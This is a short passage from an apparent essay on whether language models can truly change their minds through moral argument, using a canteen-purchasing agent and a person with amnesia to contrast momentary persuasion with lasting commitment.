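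None of the studies described here has done all of this. A model might well pass parts of it, because language models can follow moral arguments and apply them to new cases. It would be harder to show that the change was more than a new instruction the model had given itself for the rest of the conversation.

A lasting change would be harder still for most current systems. *Two notions of a goal* notes that once training stops, an agent goes on choosing actions but no longer learns new target states, whereas people do both throughout their lives. The canteen agent might be persuaded about hens on Monday and buy the cheapest eggs on Tuesday, unless its developers gave it a memory or trained it further. It may still have reflected on Monday, since even a person with severe amnesia can change her mind in an afternoon. But she would struggle to form a commitment like the one that kept the fasting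 woman concerned about prisoners for twenty years.
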